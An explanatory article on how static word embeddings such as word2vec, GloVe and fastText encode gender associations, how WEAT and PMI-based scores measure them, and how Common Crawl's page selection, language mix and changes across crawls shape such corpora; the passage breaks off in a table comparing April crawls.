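# How Common Crawl shapes static word embeddings: page selection, text dates, vocabulary and bias

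## Static word embeddings and how their bias is measured

A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one list of numbers, called a vector, which stays the same in every sentence. A training program produces the table from a large body of text, the corpus, by tracking which words appear near each other. Several of the most used English tables were trained on text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and so do words that people merely tend to associate. In one well-known table, words for science are closer to words for men, and words for the arts are closer to words for women. That pattern might come from the web pages, but the training algorithm, the formula used to measure the pattern, or chance might also contribute. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the vectors and the scores work.

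### From neighbouring words to vectors

The basic idea is older than the software. In the 1950s linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings keep similar company: *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both turn up near *eye* and *examined*. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this "distributional hypothesis" with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never met the word, but who reads of ongchoi with garlic or over rice and has seen spinach and chard in the same sort of sentence, will guess that it is a leafy green. (It is: another name for it is water spinach.)

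A program can get to the same guess by counting. It goes to every occurrence of a word in the corpus, looks at the few words on either side, and keeps a tally. The tally for a pair of words is their co-occurrence count. Here are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 |
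| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 5 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 5 |

Each row is a short vector. A full vector of this kind has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most of the entries are zero.

To compare two rows, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides by their lengths. If each vector is an arrow starting from the same point, the result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. On the three columns above, the cosine is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*. The counts for *information* are about twice those for *digital*, which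 makes its arrow about twice as long, but the cosine depends only on the proportions among a word's counts, not on the arrow's length.

Commonly used embeddings compress the same kind of information as raw counts into a few hundred numbers per word, typically 300, none of which stands for a particular neighbour. Words that appear in similar contexts still get similar vectors, because training adjusts each word's vector until it predicts the words nearby, or reproduces their counts, well. Two words with the same neighbours need to yield the same predictions, so training makes their vectors similar. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) write in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that a word's vector can be seen as representing the distribution of contexts in which the word appears.

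Two words, such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, can therefore have very similar vectors even if they never appear together. This matters for bias because a job title's vector can move closer to that of *he* when the two share neighbouring words, as well as when they appear next to each other.

*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) reports some cosine similarities from vectors trained on Common Crawl. *Scientist* has a similarity of 0.767 to *researcher*, 0.204 to *smart* and 0.036 to *instead*. The differences that bias researchers look for are usually much smaller than the gap between 0.767 and 0.204.

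### word2vec, GloVe and fastText

Three algorithms account for most of the static embeddings that people actually download.

word2vec came out of Google in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions of it. One, called CBOW, predicts a word from the words around it. The other, skip-gram, runs in the opposite direction and predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. In both cases the predictions are a means to an end: once training finishes, the vectors are what people keep.

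GloVe, short for Global Vectors, followed in 2014. It fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus, instead of moving through the text one window at a time. The similarity of two vectors therefore reflects how likely the two words are to occur close together.

fastText is skip-gram with spelling added. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, cut each word into all its sequences of three to six characters, gave every sequence a vector of its own, and took the sum (together with a vector for the whole word) as the word's vector. German *Tischtennis* thereby shares material with *Tennis*. A word that never occurred in the corpus can still get a vector, from its pieces. The scheme also marks where words begin and end, so the letters *her* inside *where* do not count as the pronoun *her*, which is just as well for anyone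 measuring gender.

All three produce static vectors, so each word has a single vector for all its meanings. *Mouse*, for example, has one vector for both the rodent and the computer device. First names such as *Will*, which is also a verb, have the same problem. Newer "contextual" models compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word.

### Two meanings of "bias"

People who work on this subject use *bias* for two different things, often in the same paragraph.

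Sampling bias, a term from survey statistics, is a difference between the collected text and the language or population it is meant to represent. If a crawler fetches too many pages from one kind of website, the corpus is biased towards that kind, whatever is written on those pages about men, women or anyone else.

Association bias is a difference in how closely a word's vector lies to the words for two social groups. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Arithmetic on such vectors can solve analogies, such as *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *nurse* lies close to *woman* but also fairly close to *man*, since all three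 words refer to people, so the difference between the two distances is what suggests a bias. But a difference is expected for a word like *brother*, whose definition includes a gender.

The usual explanation for such inequalities, given in *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019), is that people write *man* more often near *programmer* and *engineer*, and *woman* more often near *nurse* and *homemaker*, and that training on neighbouring words picks this up.

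Neither sense of bias implies the other. A perfectly representative sample of written English could still yield vectors with strong association bias, if English speakers write that way. A lopsided sample could exaggerate an association, hide it, or leave it unchanged. Association bias is not always a prejudice or a mistake. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that flower names lie closer to pleasant words than insect names do, a harmless association. They also scored 50 occupation words for closeness to female terms, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in 2015 US labour statistics. A skewed vector may therefore reflect a stereotype, a fact about who does which job, or very possibly both.

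### The Word Embedding Association Test

The paper by Caliskan and colleagues also introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which became the standard measure of association bias. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people respond to pairings of words. WEAT replaces response times with the cosine similarity between word vectors. They used existing GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and other tokens from Common Crawl.

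A WEAT needs four word lists. Two hold the target words, X and Y, and two hold the attribute words, A and B. In the science and arts test these were:

- X, science: *science, technology, physics, chemistry, Einstein, NASA, experiment, astronomy*
- Y, arts: *poetry, art, Shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama*
- A, male: *brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his, him*
- B, female: *sister, mother, aunt, grandmother, daughter, she, hers, her*

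(Each target list happens to include one famous man.)

The first step gives every target word w an association score, its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

A positive score means that the word leans male. The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

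The p-value comes from a permutation test, whose statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds the original one. For science and arts, Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.24 with a p-value of 0.01.

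Suppose the target words are two science words, with association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words, with scores of −0.04 and −0.08. The science mean is 0.08 and the arts mean is −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.084. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about 1.67.

Now halve every score.

| | Science words | Arts words | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Effect size |
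| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.04, −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 1.67 |
| Halved scores | 0.05, 0.03 | −0.02, −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.042 | 1.67 |

The effect size stays at 1.67 because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the difference of means. It therefore measures how cleanly the two groups of words separate, not how large the similarities are. Two embeddings can have the same effect size even if words in one lean towards a gender several times as strongly as in the other. Anyone comparing corpora should also look at the raw difference of means.

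The effect size also cannot exceed 2. It reaches 2 when all the science words share one score and all the arts words share another. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is slightly lower (1.94 for sixteen target words, 1.73 for four), so the invented 1.67 is close to the maximum for four words.

It is far from statistically significant, though. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, and the statistic for those splits is 0.28, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. The real arrangement gives the largest value, but a random split would match it one time in six, and that is the lowest p-value four words can give. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, which allows much smaller p-values. This example illustrates the warning in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) that a large effect size does not guarantee a higher degree of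 significance.

Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, not people. A p-value of 0.01 means that few other ways of dividing these sixteen words would separate them as well. It does not show whether a different collection of web pages, or a second training run on the same pages, would give a similar score. WEAT has other faults, including sensitivity to how common the words are.

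### Reading bias straight from the counts

Bias can also be measured without training any vectors. The tool for this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log ( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

P(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words within a set distance of each other, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each word on its own. If the words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and PMI is zero. A positive PMI means that the words occur together more often than they would by chance. PMI can also be calculated for a list of words A by counting any word in A as an occurrence of A.

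Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, build a bias score from this by subtraction. Let A now be the female words and B the male words, so that a positive score leans female (the reverse of the WEAT example above). Since P(x, A) / P(A) is just P(x|A), the probability of meeting x in the neighbourhood of a word from A, the score simplifies:

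PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log ( P(x|A) / P(x) ) − log ( P(x|B) / P(x) ) = log ( P(x|A) / P(x|B) )

The overall frequency of x cancels out, leaving a score that can be interpreted directly, unlike a difference of cosines. In a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, *nurse* scored about 1.316. Undoing the logarithm gives 3.73, so *nurse* was 3.73 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one.

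Dividing by each group's own total matters because corpora rarely mention men and women equally often. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) report that *he* appears 11.8 million times in the 2021 English Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million times. They call this imbalance a type of bias in itself, but separate from the stereotyped contexts that association scores are supposed to capture. A word with no gender association would still occur near *he* more than three times as often as near *she*, so raw counts would make it look male even though its PMI-based score would be zero.

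A score calculated from counts also has a margin of error. If x occurs f times near the female words and g times near the male words, the standard error of the score is roughly √(1/f + 1/g). The 95 per cent interval extends about 0.44 either side of the score with 100 and 25 occurrences, and about 0.04 with 10,000 and 2,500. The formula assumes that the occurrences are independent, so it can understate the error for web text, where the same passage may appear on many pages.

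Direct counting may be too crude a measure of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse* because writers mention only what is unusual, so a naive count of that pair would make *nurse* a masculine word. Trained vectors partly avoid this by drawing on shared neighbours. The problem also seems less serious when the gender lists include pronouns and the window is ten words wide, since *nurse* scored clearly female on Wikipedia with those settings. In two tests by Valentini and colleagues, counting did about as well as training. The correlation with US data on women's share of occupations was 0.69 for the PMI-based score and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. For androgynous first names, it was 0.78 against 0.75.

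The main weakness of a PMI-based score is sparse data. If a job title never occurs near any female word, the logarithm is undefined unless the researcher adds a small constant to the count, and the score cannot draw on data from synonyms as vectors can. However, the score reflects only words that occurred near each other in the corpus, so a researcher can find the passages responsible. A cosine alone does not show whether the similarity arose because the words occurred together or because they shared neighbours.

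### Who still uses static embeddings

Large language models have replaced static embeddings for most tasks. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), who trained new GloVe vectors on more recent text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, still consider static embeddings useful in low-resource settings, in systems that must run on little computing power, and in research that requires inspecting what a model contains. People who use GloVe's 2014 vectors for these purposes have no entry for *covid*, because the training text is too old. The makers of those vectors also did not carefully document which versions of the data they used or how they prepared it.

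In social science, word vectors serve as evidence about people. *Sexist textbooks* used co-occurrence counts and word2vec to look for gender stereotypes in 1,255 textbooks from 34 countries, and its findings are about those textbooks. Bailey and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from fastText vectors trained on Common Crawl's May 2017 release, which has over 630 billion words. They found that words such as *person* and *humanity* lie closer to words for men than to words for women, and they read this as a bias in "our species' collective view of itself". They also acknowledge that Common Crawl comes without documentation of its contents and that the text is probably mostly English. Even if the cosine similarities are sound, generalizing from those web pages to the species assumes that the pages are a representative sample, which can't be checked without knowing which pages the crawler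 fetched and who wrote them.

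## How Common Crawl chooses pages and what it contains

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit that has run a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them, since 2008. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, the year he left Google. According to Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, he started the project because he worried that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have web data that only large search companies could then collect. Elbaz still chairs the board, and his family's foundation supplies most of the money. Common Crawl had about 18 staff in 2026. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, the longer version of the same study, counted three employees in 2023.

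Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, and anyone can download it free from Amazon's servers. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Each crawl covers only a fraction of the URLs (web addresses) on Common Crawl's internal list. In August 2023 the list held 25 billion URLs, while a crawl from that period included about three billion pages, or roughly one in eight.

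### Where the URLs come from

The internal list is a database called CrawlDB. For each URL it records, among other things, when the crawler last tried the page and how highly the page's site ranks. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by the main crawl engineer, describes how the database took in URLs at that time:

- About 4 billion were links sampled from the pages of the preceding crawl.
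- About 4 billion came from 20 million sitemaps, which are files where a site lists its own pages for crawlers.
- About 1.5 billion came from a quick one-day crawl that started at 40 million home pages and followed links from there.

For another crawl, Common Crawl started from 60 million home pages and added 3 million URLs of pages in 130 less-represented languages. In December 2024 it also began asking speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites. Otherwise, the crawler can find a page only through a link or a sitemap, no matter how many people read it.

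### Harmonic centrality

Since the crawler can't fetch everything on its list, it needs a way to choose. From 2017 it has relied on a ranking of domains by harmonic centrality (earlier crawls used other rankings, including one donated by a search engine called blekko). A domain is a registered name such as wikipedia.org, and a host is one full name under it, such as en.wikipedia.org. The harmonic centrality of a site x is

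H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over all hosts y from which a chain of links leads to x, and d(y, x) is the number of links in the shortest such chain. Suppose three hosts link directly to a site and four more can reach it in two steps. The direct linkers contribute 1 each and the others ½ each, so the site scores 3 + 2 = 5. A site that nobody links to scores zero. Common Crawl also computes this measure for whole domains and uses those scores to guide its crawler.

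Under this formula, a site scores higher the closer it is to the rest of the web. If a popular site with links from 1,000 other sites links to a new blog, the blog scores 1 for the popular site and ½ for each of the 1,000, or 501 in total. A blog with direct links from 100 sites that have no incoming links themselves scores only 100.

The same arithmetic works against sites that are many links away from most of the web, as sites in a smaller language may be if they link mostly to each other. Common Crawl's link graph for June to August 2026 has 119.7 million domains. Suppose 60 million of them can reach an English site in three steps and a Malayalam site in four. Those domains would give the English site 20 million points and the Malayalam site 15 million. A few hundred extra links from otherwise isolated Malayalam sites would add only a few hundred points, a tiny fraction of the 5-million-point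 gap.

The ranking probably also creates a feedback loop. Common Crawl computes the ranking from the links in three monthly crawls and uses it to guide the next three. If the crawler visits few sites in a community, it records few of the links between them, and their scores stay low. Baack argues that this kind of selection makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included. That follows from how the ranking works, but he did not count the missing sites, so the size of the effect is unknown.

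Common Crawl's engineers prefer harmonic centrality to PageRank, the measure Google made famous, because they find it harder for spammers to inflate. PageRank gives a link more weight when it comes from an important page, whereas harmonic centrality treats all linking sites alike and depends only on their distance. The choice affects where sites rank. For example, in a 2022 ranking, Stanford University's domain came 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank.

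Because the score applies to the whole domain, a writer's work has a chance of being crawled that also depends on where it is hosted. In 2021, wordpress.com ranked 18th among all domains and blogspot.com ranked 24th. A blog hosted on either platform shares its rank, while the same blog on its own new domain would start near the bottom.

### Budgets, permission and fetching

A domain's rank sets its budget, meaning the number of URLs that the crawler may take from it. Nagel gives the limits for 2022:

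| | Top domains | Lowest-ranked or new domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URLs per domain | 35,000,000 | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains per domain | 500,000 | 6 |

Domains in between get budgets on a logarithmic scale. These budgets are upper limits, and they restrict very large sites the most. The English Wikipedia has about seven million articles on a single host, so one crawl under these limits could hold only about 2 per cent of them. The crawler knew of 5.9 million subdomains of wordpress.com and could visit at most one in twelve. A plumber's website with 30 pages fits within the smallest budget, so the crawler can take all of it.

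Within a budget, Common Crawl prioritizes pages by their domain's score, adjusted for the links each page receives. The score rises if the URL is new or the crawler has not visited it recently. The crawler also tracks how often a page changes. It returns less and less often to pages that stay the same, as Common Crawl (2026) explains in *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl*. A single crawl used to train an embedding may therefore lack stable pages that an earlier crawl captured.

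Crawls still revisit many pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of about 65 pages per domain. Only 0.7 billion of the URLs were new, and the crawler had visited the other two thirds before. Combining several crawls into one corpus therefore adds much less new text than the page counts suggest.

Before fetching pages from a host, the crawler checks the host's robots.txt, a file in which the owner states what crawlers may visit. Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose default rules keep crawlers out of search results and comment threads. He considers this helpful because well-written rules keep the crawler away from duplicated and personal material. As a result, an embedding trained on the crawl learns from the newspaper's articles but not from its readers' comments. Facebook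 and other big social media platforms have long blocked the crawler from most or all of their pages, and a growing number of publishers now do the same. The crawler also cannot log in, so it misses private groups and subscriber-only pages.

The crawler deliberately waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, and in 2023 it took 14 days to work through its list. At that pace, one host could yield at most about 242,000 pages per crawl, even without a budget. In Nagel's figures, the crawler fetched about 3 billion of the 4 billion URLs on its list. The others failed for reasons such as missing pages, robots.txt rules, network trouble, or breakdowns of the cheap rented machines that do the fetching.

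The way the crawler requests pages tilts the result towards English. Each request comes from a data centre in Northern Virginia and carries a header that lists American English as the preferred language. A site with versions in several languages may respond with the English one or redirect the crawler to it. The crawl also favours sites it can fetch quickly, which puts distant sites at a disadvantage. Pages under .com took 1.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 under Indonesia's .id and 1.9 to 2.0 under Iran's .ir and Vietnam's .vn. Nagel lists these as reasons why English is "potentially overrepresented", but does not estimate how many pages each one adds.

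### What Common Crawl stores

Each crawl comes in three main kinds of file, with these compressed sizes for August 2026:

| File | Contents | Size (tebibytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WARC | The server's full response: the page's HTML code, the technical headers and the capture date | 84.78 |
| WAT | Metadata from the page and its headers, and its links | 13.92 |
| WET | The plain text of the page | 5.84 |

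WET files are the obvious starting point for an embedding. Their text has no HTML markup, but it still includes navigation menus, headers and footers, so words like *home*, *login* and *contact* appear next to each other on many pages. Separating an article from its menu requires going back to the WARC file.

The crawler does not keep images or videos, so what it collects from some sites is nearly worthless as a sample of them. In a 2022 discussion, Nagel recalled asking with Elbaz whether it was useful to crawl a few hundred thousand YouTube pages, since they are a tiny fraction of the site and the archive has only a little text from each. They dropped the question because one can find a reason to exclude almost any site. Common Crawl also cuts off the ends of very long pages. The limit was one mebibyte until March 2025 and has been five since then.

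Common Crawl shuffles pages before writing them to WARC files, so each file is roughly a random sample of its crawl. The August 2026 crawl has 100,000 of these files, with about 21,400 pages each. Researchers need only a handful of files to estimate the share of a common kind of page, without downloading the other 84 tebibytes.

### Languages and countries

English is by far the largest language in the archive. Nagel gives official figures of 44.0 per cent of pages in 2018 and 46.6 per cent in 2022. Among the other languages he lists, Russian had the largest share in 2022, at 5.9 per cent, followed by German (5.6), Chinese and Japanese (4.7 each), French (4.5) and Spanish (4.4). More recently, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, put English at 42.1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages and 18.5 per cent of the world's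 speakers.

These shares depend on how pages are counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a study of pages from 71 crawls discussed below, puts the English share at about three fifths, probably partly because it groups bilingual pages with English ones and leaves out pages with little text. Common Crawl's own language labels begin in August 2018, so they do not cover the May 2017 crawl that Bailey and colleagues used.

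For smaller languages, a few sites can supply a noticeable part of the text. Malayalam, a language of southern India, accounted for about 0.02 per cent of all pages in 2022. In one crawl from late that year, the Malayalam Wikipedia supplied 4.0 per cent of the Malayalam pages, and the Malayalam editions of two news sites supplied another 4.4 per cent. An embedding trained on that text would noticeably reflect the habits of those three sites' editors.

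Whoever trains an English embedding will normally discard the other languages first, so the important question is whose English remains. Some of it comes from the English versions of foreign companies' and institutions' websites, which the crawler's request header helps to bring in.

The ending of a web address gives a rough indication of where a page's author lives, which Common Crawl does not record. Common Crawl groups the endings by continent where it can. The table shows the percentage of pages in each group for 2017, 2019 and 2026 up to March. Bailey and colleagues relied on a crawl from 2017, and Google made C4, a widely used cleaned corpus of English text, from the April 2019 crawl.

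| Address ending | 2017 | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .com and .net | 60.8 | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| European | 21.5 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| Asian | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| .org | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| South American | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| North American | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Oceanian | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| .edu | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| African | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| .gov and .mil | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Other | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

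The largest national domain endings in 2026 are Russia's .ru with 4.6 per cent, Germany's .de with 4.4, Japan's .jp with 2.5 and Britain's .uk with 2.0. North America's tiny share is misleading because most American sites use .com. Many sites elsewhere also use .com, so nearly half of the archive can't be located by its domain endings. The figures cover all languages, so a corpus like C4, from which Google removed the non-English pages, would have a smaller share of addresses ending in .ru or .de.

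### Kinds of site and harmful text

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) breaks down the million most visited websites by topic, but not the sites in the crawl. Shopping and auction sites are the largest group at 18.6 per cent, followed by business, education, entertainment and technology at between 7.6 and 10.5 per cent each. Adult sites make up 20.3 per cent of the top thousand but only 3.7 per cent of the top million. A crawl that draws on more than 30 million domains includes many less visited sites, so its mix of topics may differ. If shopping sites are as common in the crawl, a good part of its text is product descriptions.

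Some of the crawled pages are spam. In October 2017, the crawler fetched 56 million pages, 1.5 per cent of that crawl, from 70,000 domains in a cluster of interlinked spam sites. Nagel then set a limit on subdomains and wrote simple rules to detect such clusters, such as flagging a low-ranking domain with far too many outgoing links. Common Crawl accepts that a little spam will remain. The main concern is that a spam cluster can trap the crawler and crowd out other pages.

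Common Crawl leaves hate speech and pornography in its archive on purpose. Its director told Baack that someone might want to measure how common hate speech is in a certain country, and could not do so if the archive had removed it. Users of the data are supposed to filter it themselves. Baack cites a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano that found a significant amount of both hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl. The study covers crawls from 2021 or earlier, and it appeared after the best-known GloVe and fastText vectors had come out.

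Text of this kind could affect association bias more than its share of pages suggests. A small amount of pornography will hardly change the vector of a common word like *she*, which occurs everywhere. But a word that is rare elsewhere, such as a slur or the name of a small ethnic group, might get much of its vector from hostile pages. The word list that Google used to filter C4 also removed innocuous pages from gay and transgender communities.

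### People, the web, the crawl and its readers

The sample can go wrong in at least two steps between people and a corpus, and in a third if the text is supposed to reflect what people read.

The people who write web pages are not a representative sample of the population, since many people publish nothing and a few publish thousands of pages. Language is the easiest trait to check, but estimates differ widely. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that 20.1 per cent of all web pages are in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English as the content language of 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026.

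| Source | What the figure covers | English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and colleagues | The world's speakers | 18.5 |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the whole web | 20.1 |
| OBDILCI | A list of the million most visited sites | 21.8 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Pages in Common Crawl | 42.1 |
| W3Techs | Websites | 49.5 |
| *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* | The million most visited sites | 50.5 |

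If OBDILCI is right, English has about the same share of the web as of the world's speakers, and the crawl doubles that share. If W3Techs is right, English dominates the web, and its share of the crawl is slightly smaller. The two disagree partly because one counts pages and the other counts websites. The choice of sites alone can't explain the disagreement, since two estimates for about a million popular sites are just as far apart, at 21.8 and 50.5 per cent. Any reading of these numbers is a guess, but the methods may well differ in whether they count a site with versions in ten languages once or ten times.

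Writers' sex, age and income are even harder to determine, because web pages aren't labeled with them. An embedding that places *science* near *he* could reflect what English speakers in general write or what people who run websites write, and page counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The crawl is also a selection from the web, and nobody can say what percentage of the web it covers. Behrendt (2022) asked Common Crawl's mailing list for that figure in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* Henry Thompson, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, replied that the question has no answer, because servers generate many pages on request, depending on the time of day or the visitor's location, so there is no "entire" web to measure the crawl against. Counting domains gives a partial answer. The August 2026 crawl has 33.1 million domains, about 28 per cent of the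 119.7 million in that summer's link graph, which itself includes only domains the crawler has come across.

Finally, the mix of pages in Common Crawl differs from the mix that people read. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sorts pages from 71 crawls by PageRank, which it uses as a stand-in for exposure. The top group has 4.2 per cent of the pages and 30.2 per cent of the total PageRank, while the bottom group has 38.0 per cent of the pages and 21.3 per cent of the PageRank. PageRank is computed from links, not visits, so the true imbalance could be larger or smaller. Co-occurrence counts are not weighted by readership, so a sentence on an abandoned blog adds as much to them as the same sentence on a page with a million readers.

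### What a representative sample would be

Baack mainly objects that people who build language models treat Common Crawl as a copy of the internet. He argues that they take a fairly small selection of mostly English pages to represent the whole world's population, which hides problems of fairness. His evidence about the archive is stronger than his evidence about the builders. He interviewed two senior people at Common Crawl and read its documents and mailing list, but he interviewed no builders, and two of his examples of the "entire internet" claim come from a consultancy and a journalist. His objection does apply to Bailey and colleagues' use of word vectors as evidence about humanity.

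Common Crawl's director called the crawl an "academic sampling of the web", and its crawl engineer told Baack that the idea of an archive of the entire web is "absolutely not true". The engineer thought the crawl was "reasonably representative", though the staff were unsure in what way. Nagel's slides divide the question of how representative it is into breadth (how many different sites the crawl covers), depth (how much of each site), regional and language coverage, and the amount of near-duplicate text. These aims conflict because, with a fixed number of pages, going deeper into Wikipedia means visiting fewer small sites. The director also saw a conflict between size and quality, since a crawl ten times as large would include more low-ranked pages and more junk.

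More recently, the stated aim has become broader. In *Q2 2026 Update*, executive director Skrenta (2026) says that the dataset should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture", but gives no measure of how close the project is to this goal.

A survey statistician would want to know every page's chance of selection, because researchers could then give extra weight to the kinds of page that the sample is short of. Common Crawl's pages do not have equal chances, and outsiders can't easily work them out, since they depend on links, budgets, earlier visits and chance network problems. Three Common Crawl engineers have tried to model the process. According to Common Crawl's published summary, a model in which all domains behave alike did not fit the crawls from 2020 to 2025. A model with a persistent core of domains and a changing shell around it fit better, though the shell itself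 was not uniform.

It is also hard to tell whether the ranking picks the right sites. Nagel compared it with other public rankings and felt unable to say which was better. Those rankings cover only the top million sites, while the crawler has to choose among tens of millions. Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, once had the job of measuring how well blekko's crawler chose what to crawl, and by his own account he made no progress.

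## How crawls from different years differ

Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web and tries to make it representative, but it has changed how it samples over the years. It has drawn URLs from different sources, fetched far more pages in some months than in others, and become much better at avoiding duplicates. Many website owners have also started blocking the crawler. Any of these changes can alter a word's count, so a word with a higher count in a 2024 crawl than in a 2014 crawl may not have become more common on the web.

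### Where the URLs came from

A crawler starts from a list of URLs called seeds. According to Nagel's timeline, Common Crawl relied partly on donated seeds from 2013 to 2018. At first they came from the search engine blekko, which also supplied rankings. Common Crawl still thanked blekko for URLs when it released the January 2015 crawl.

Then IBM bought blekko, and the rankings stopped. Meusel (2015), in *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list what had replaced them. Stephen Merity, a data scientist at Common Crawl, answered that the crawler was still working through a list of mostly blekko URLs, which he called "certainly not optimal". The list was also ageing, so a site that opened in the summer of 2015 probably had little chance of being crawled. Christian Buck, a user who kept language statistics for each domain, said the blekko-based crawls were strongly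 skewed towards English compared with the 2012 crawl.

Common Crawl then widened the list in steps:

- In May 2016, the search-marketing company Moz donated 400 million URLs, which Common Crawl used alongside the seeds from the preceding crawl.
- By September 2016, the database held more than 7 billion URLs, mostly from blekko and Moz. Nagel (2016), in *how complete is CommonCrawl?*, explained to a puzzled user that the crawler did not follow links directly, because doing so brought in too many duplicates and too much spam.
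- That September and October, the crawler also took URLs from the sitemaps of popular sites, up to 200,000 per domain in October. Common Crawl (2016) added 14 million European domain names as well, under endings such as .de, .fr and .pl.
- In 2017 came the ranking by harmonic centrality.
- In April 2018, Common Crawl drew seeds from a million feeds, in which sites announce new items, and from a side crawl that went up to four links away from the home pages of leading sites.

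New seeds can change a crawl abruptly. The October 2016 crawl had 3.25 billion pages, and 2 billion of their URLs, or about 62 per cent, were in no earlier crawl, according to Common Crawl's *October 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016). In Common Crawl's later announcements, the share was 35 per cent for December 2019 and 31 per cent for January 2020. If a word is more common in the October 2016 crawl than in crawls from that summer, the reason may be that it is more common on the sites Common Crawl had just added.

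Among the best-known embeddings, the GloVe vectors came out in 2014, before any of these additions. The fastText vectors that Bailey and colleagues used come from the May 2017 crawl, after Moz, the sitemaps and the European domains had been added.

Mistakes can also change the mix of sites. On 22 September 2022, Common Crawl saved a faulty exclusion list that blocked some two-level country domains (the same type as .co.uk), and it did not fix the list until 27 October 2023. If words typical of an affected country became less frequent during those 13 months, this error could be the entire cause.

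### The size and number of crawls

Thompson and Tong (2018), in *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?*, compared four April crawls, with figures from Common Crawl's engineer:

| Crawl | Pages fetched (billions) | Different URLs (billions) | Repeated URLs (%) | Repeated pages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2014 | 2.64 | 1.72 | 34.9 | 14.8 |
| April 2015 | 2.12 | 1.93 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
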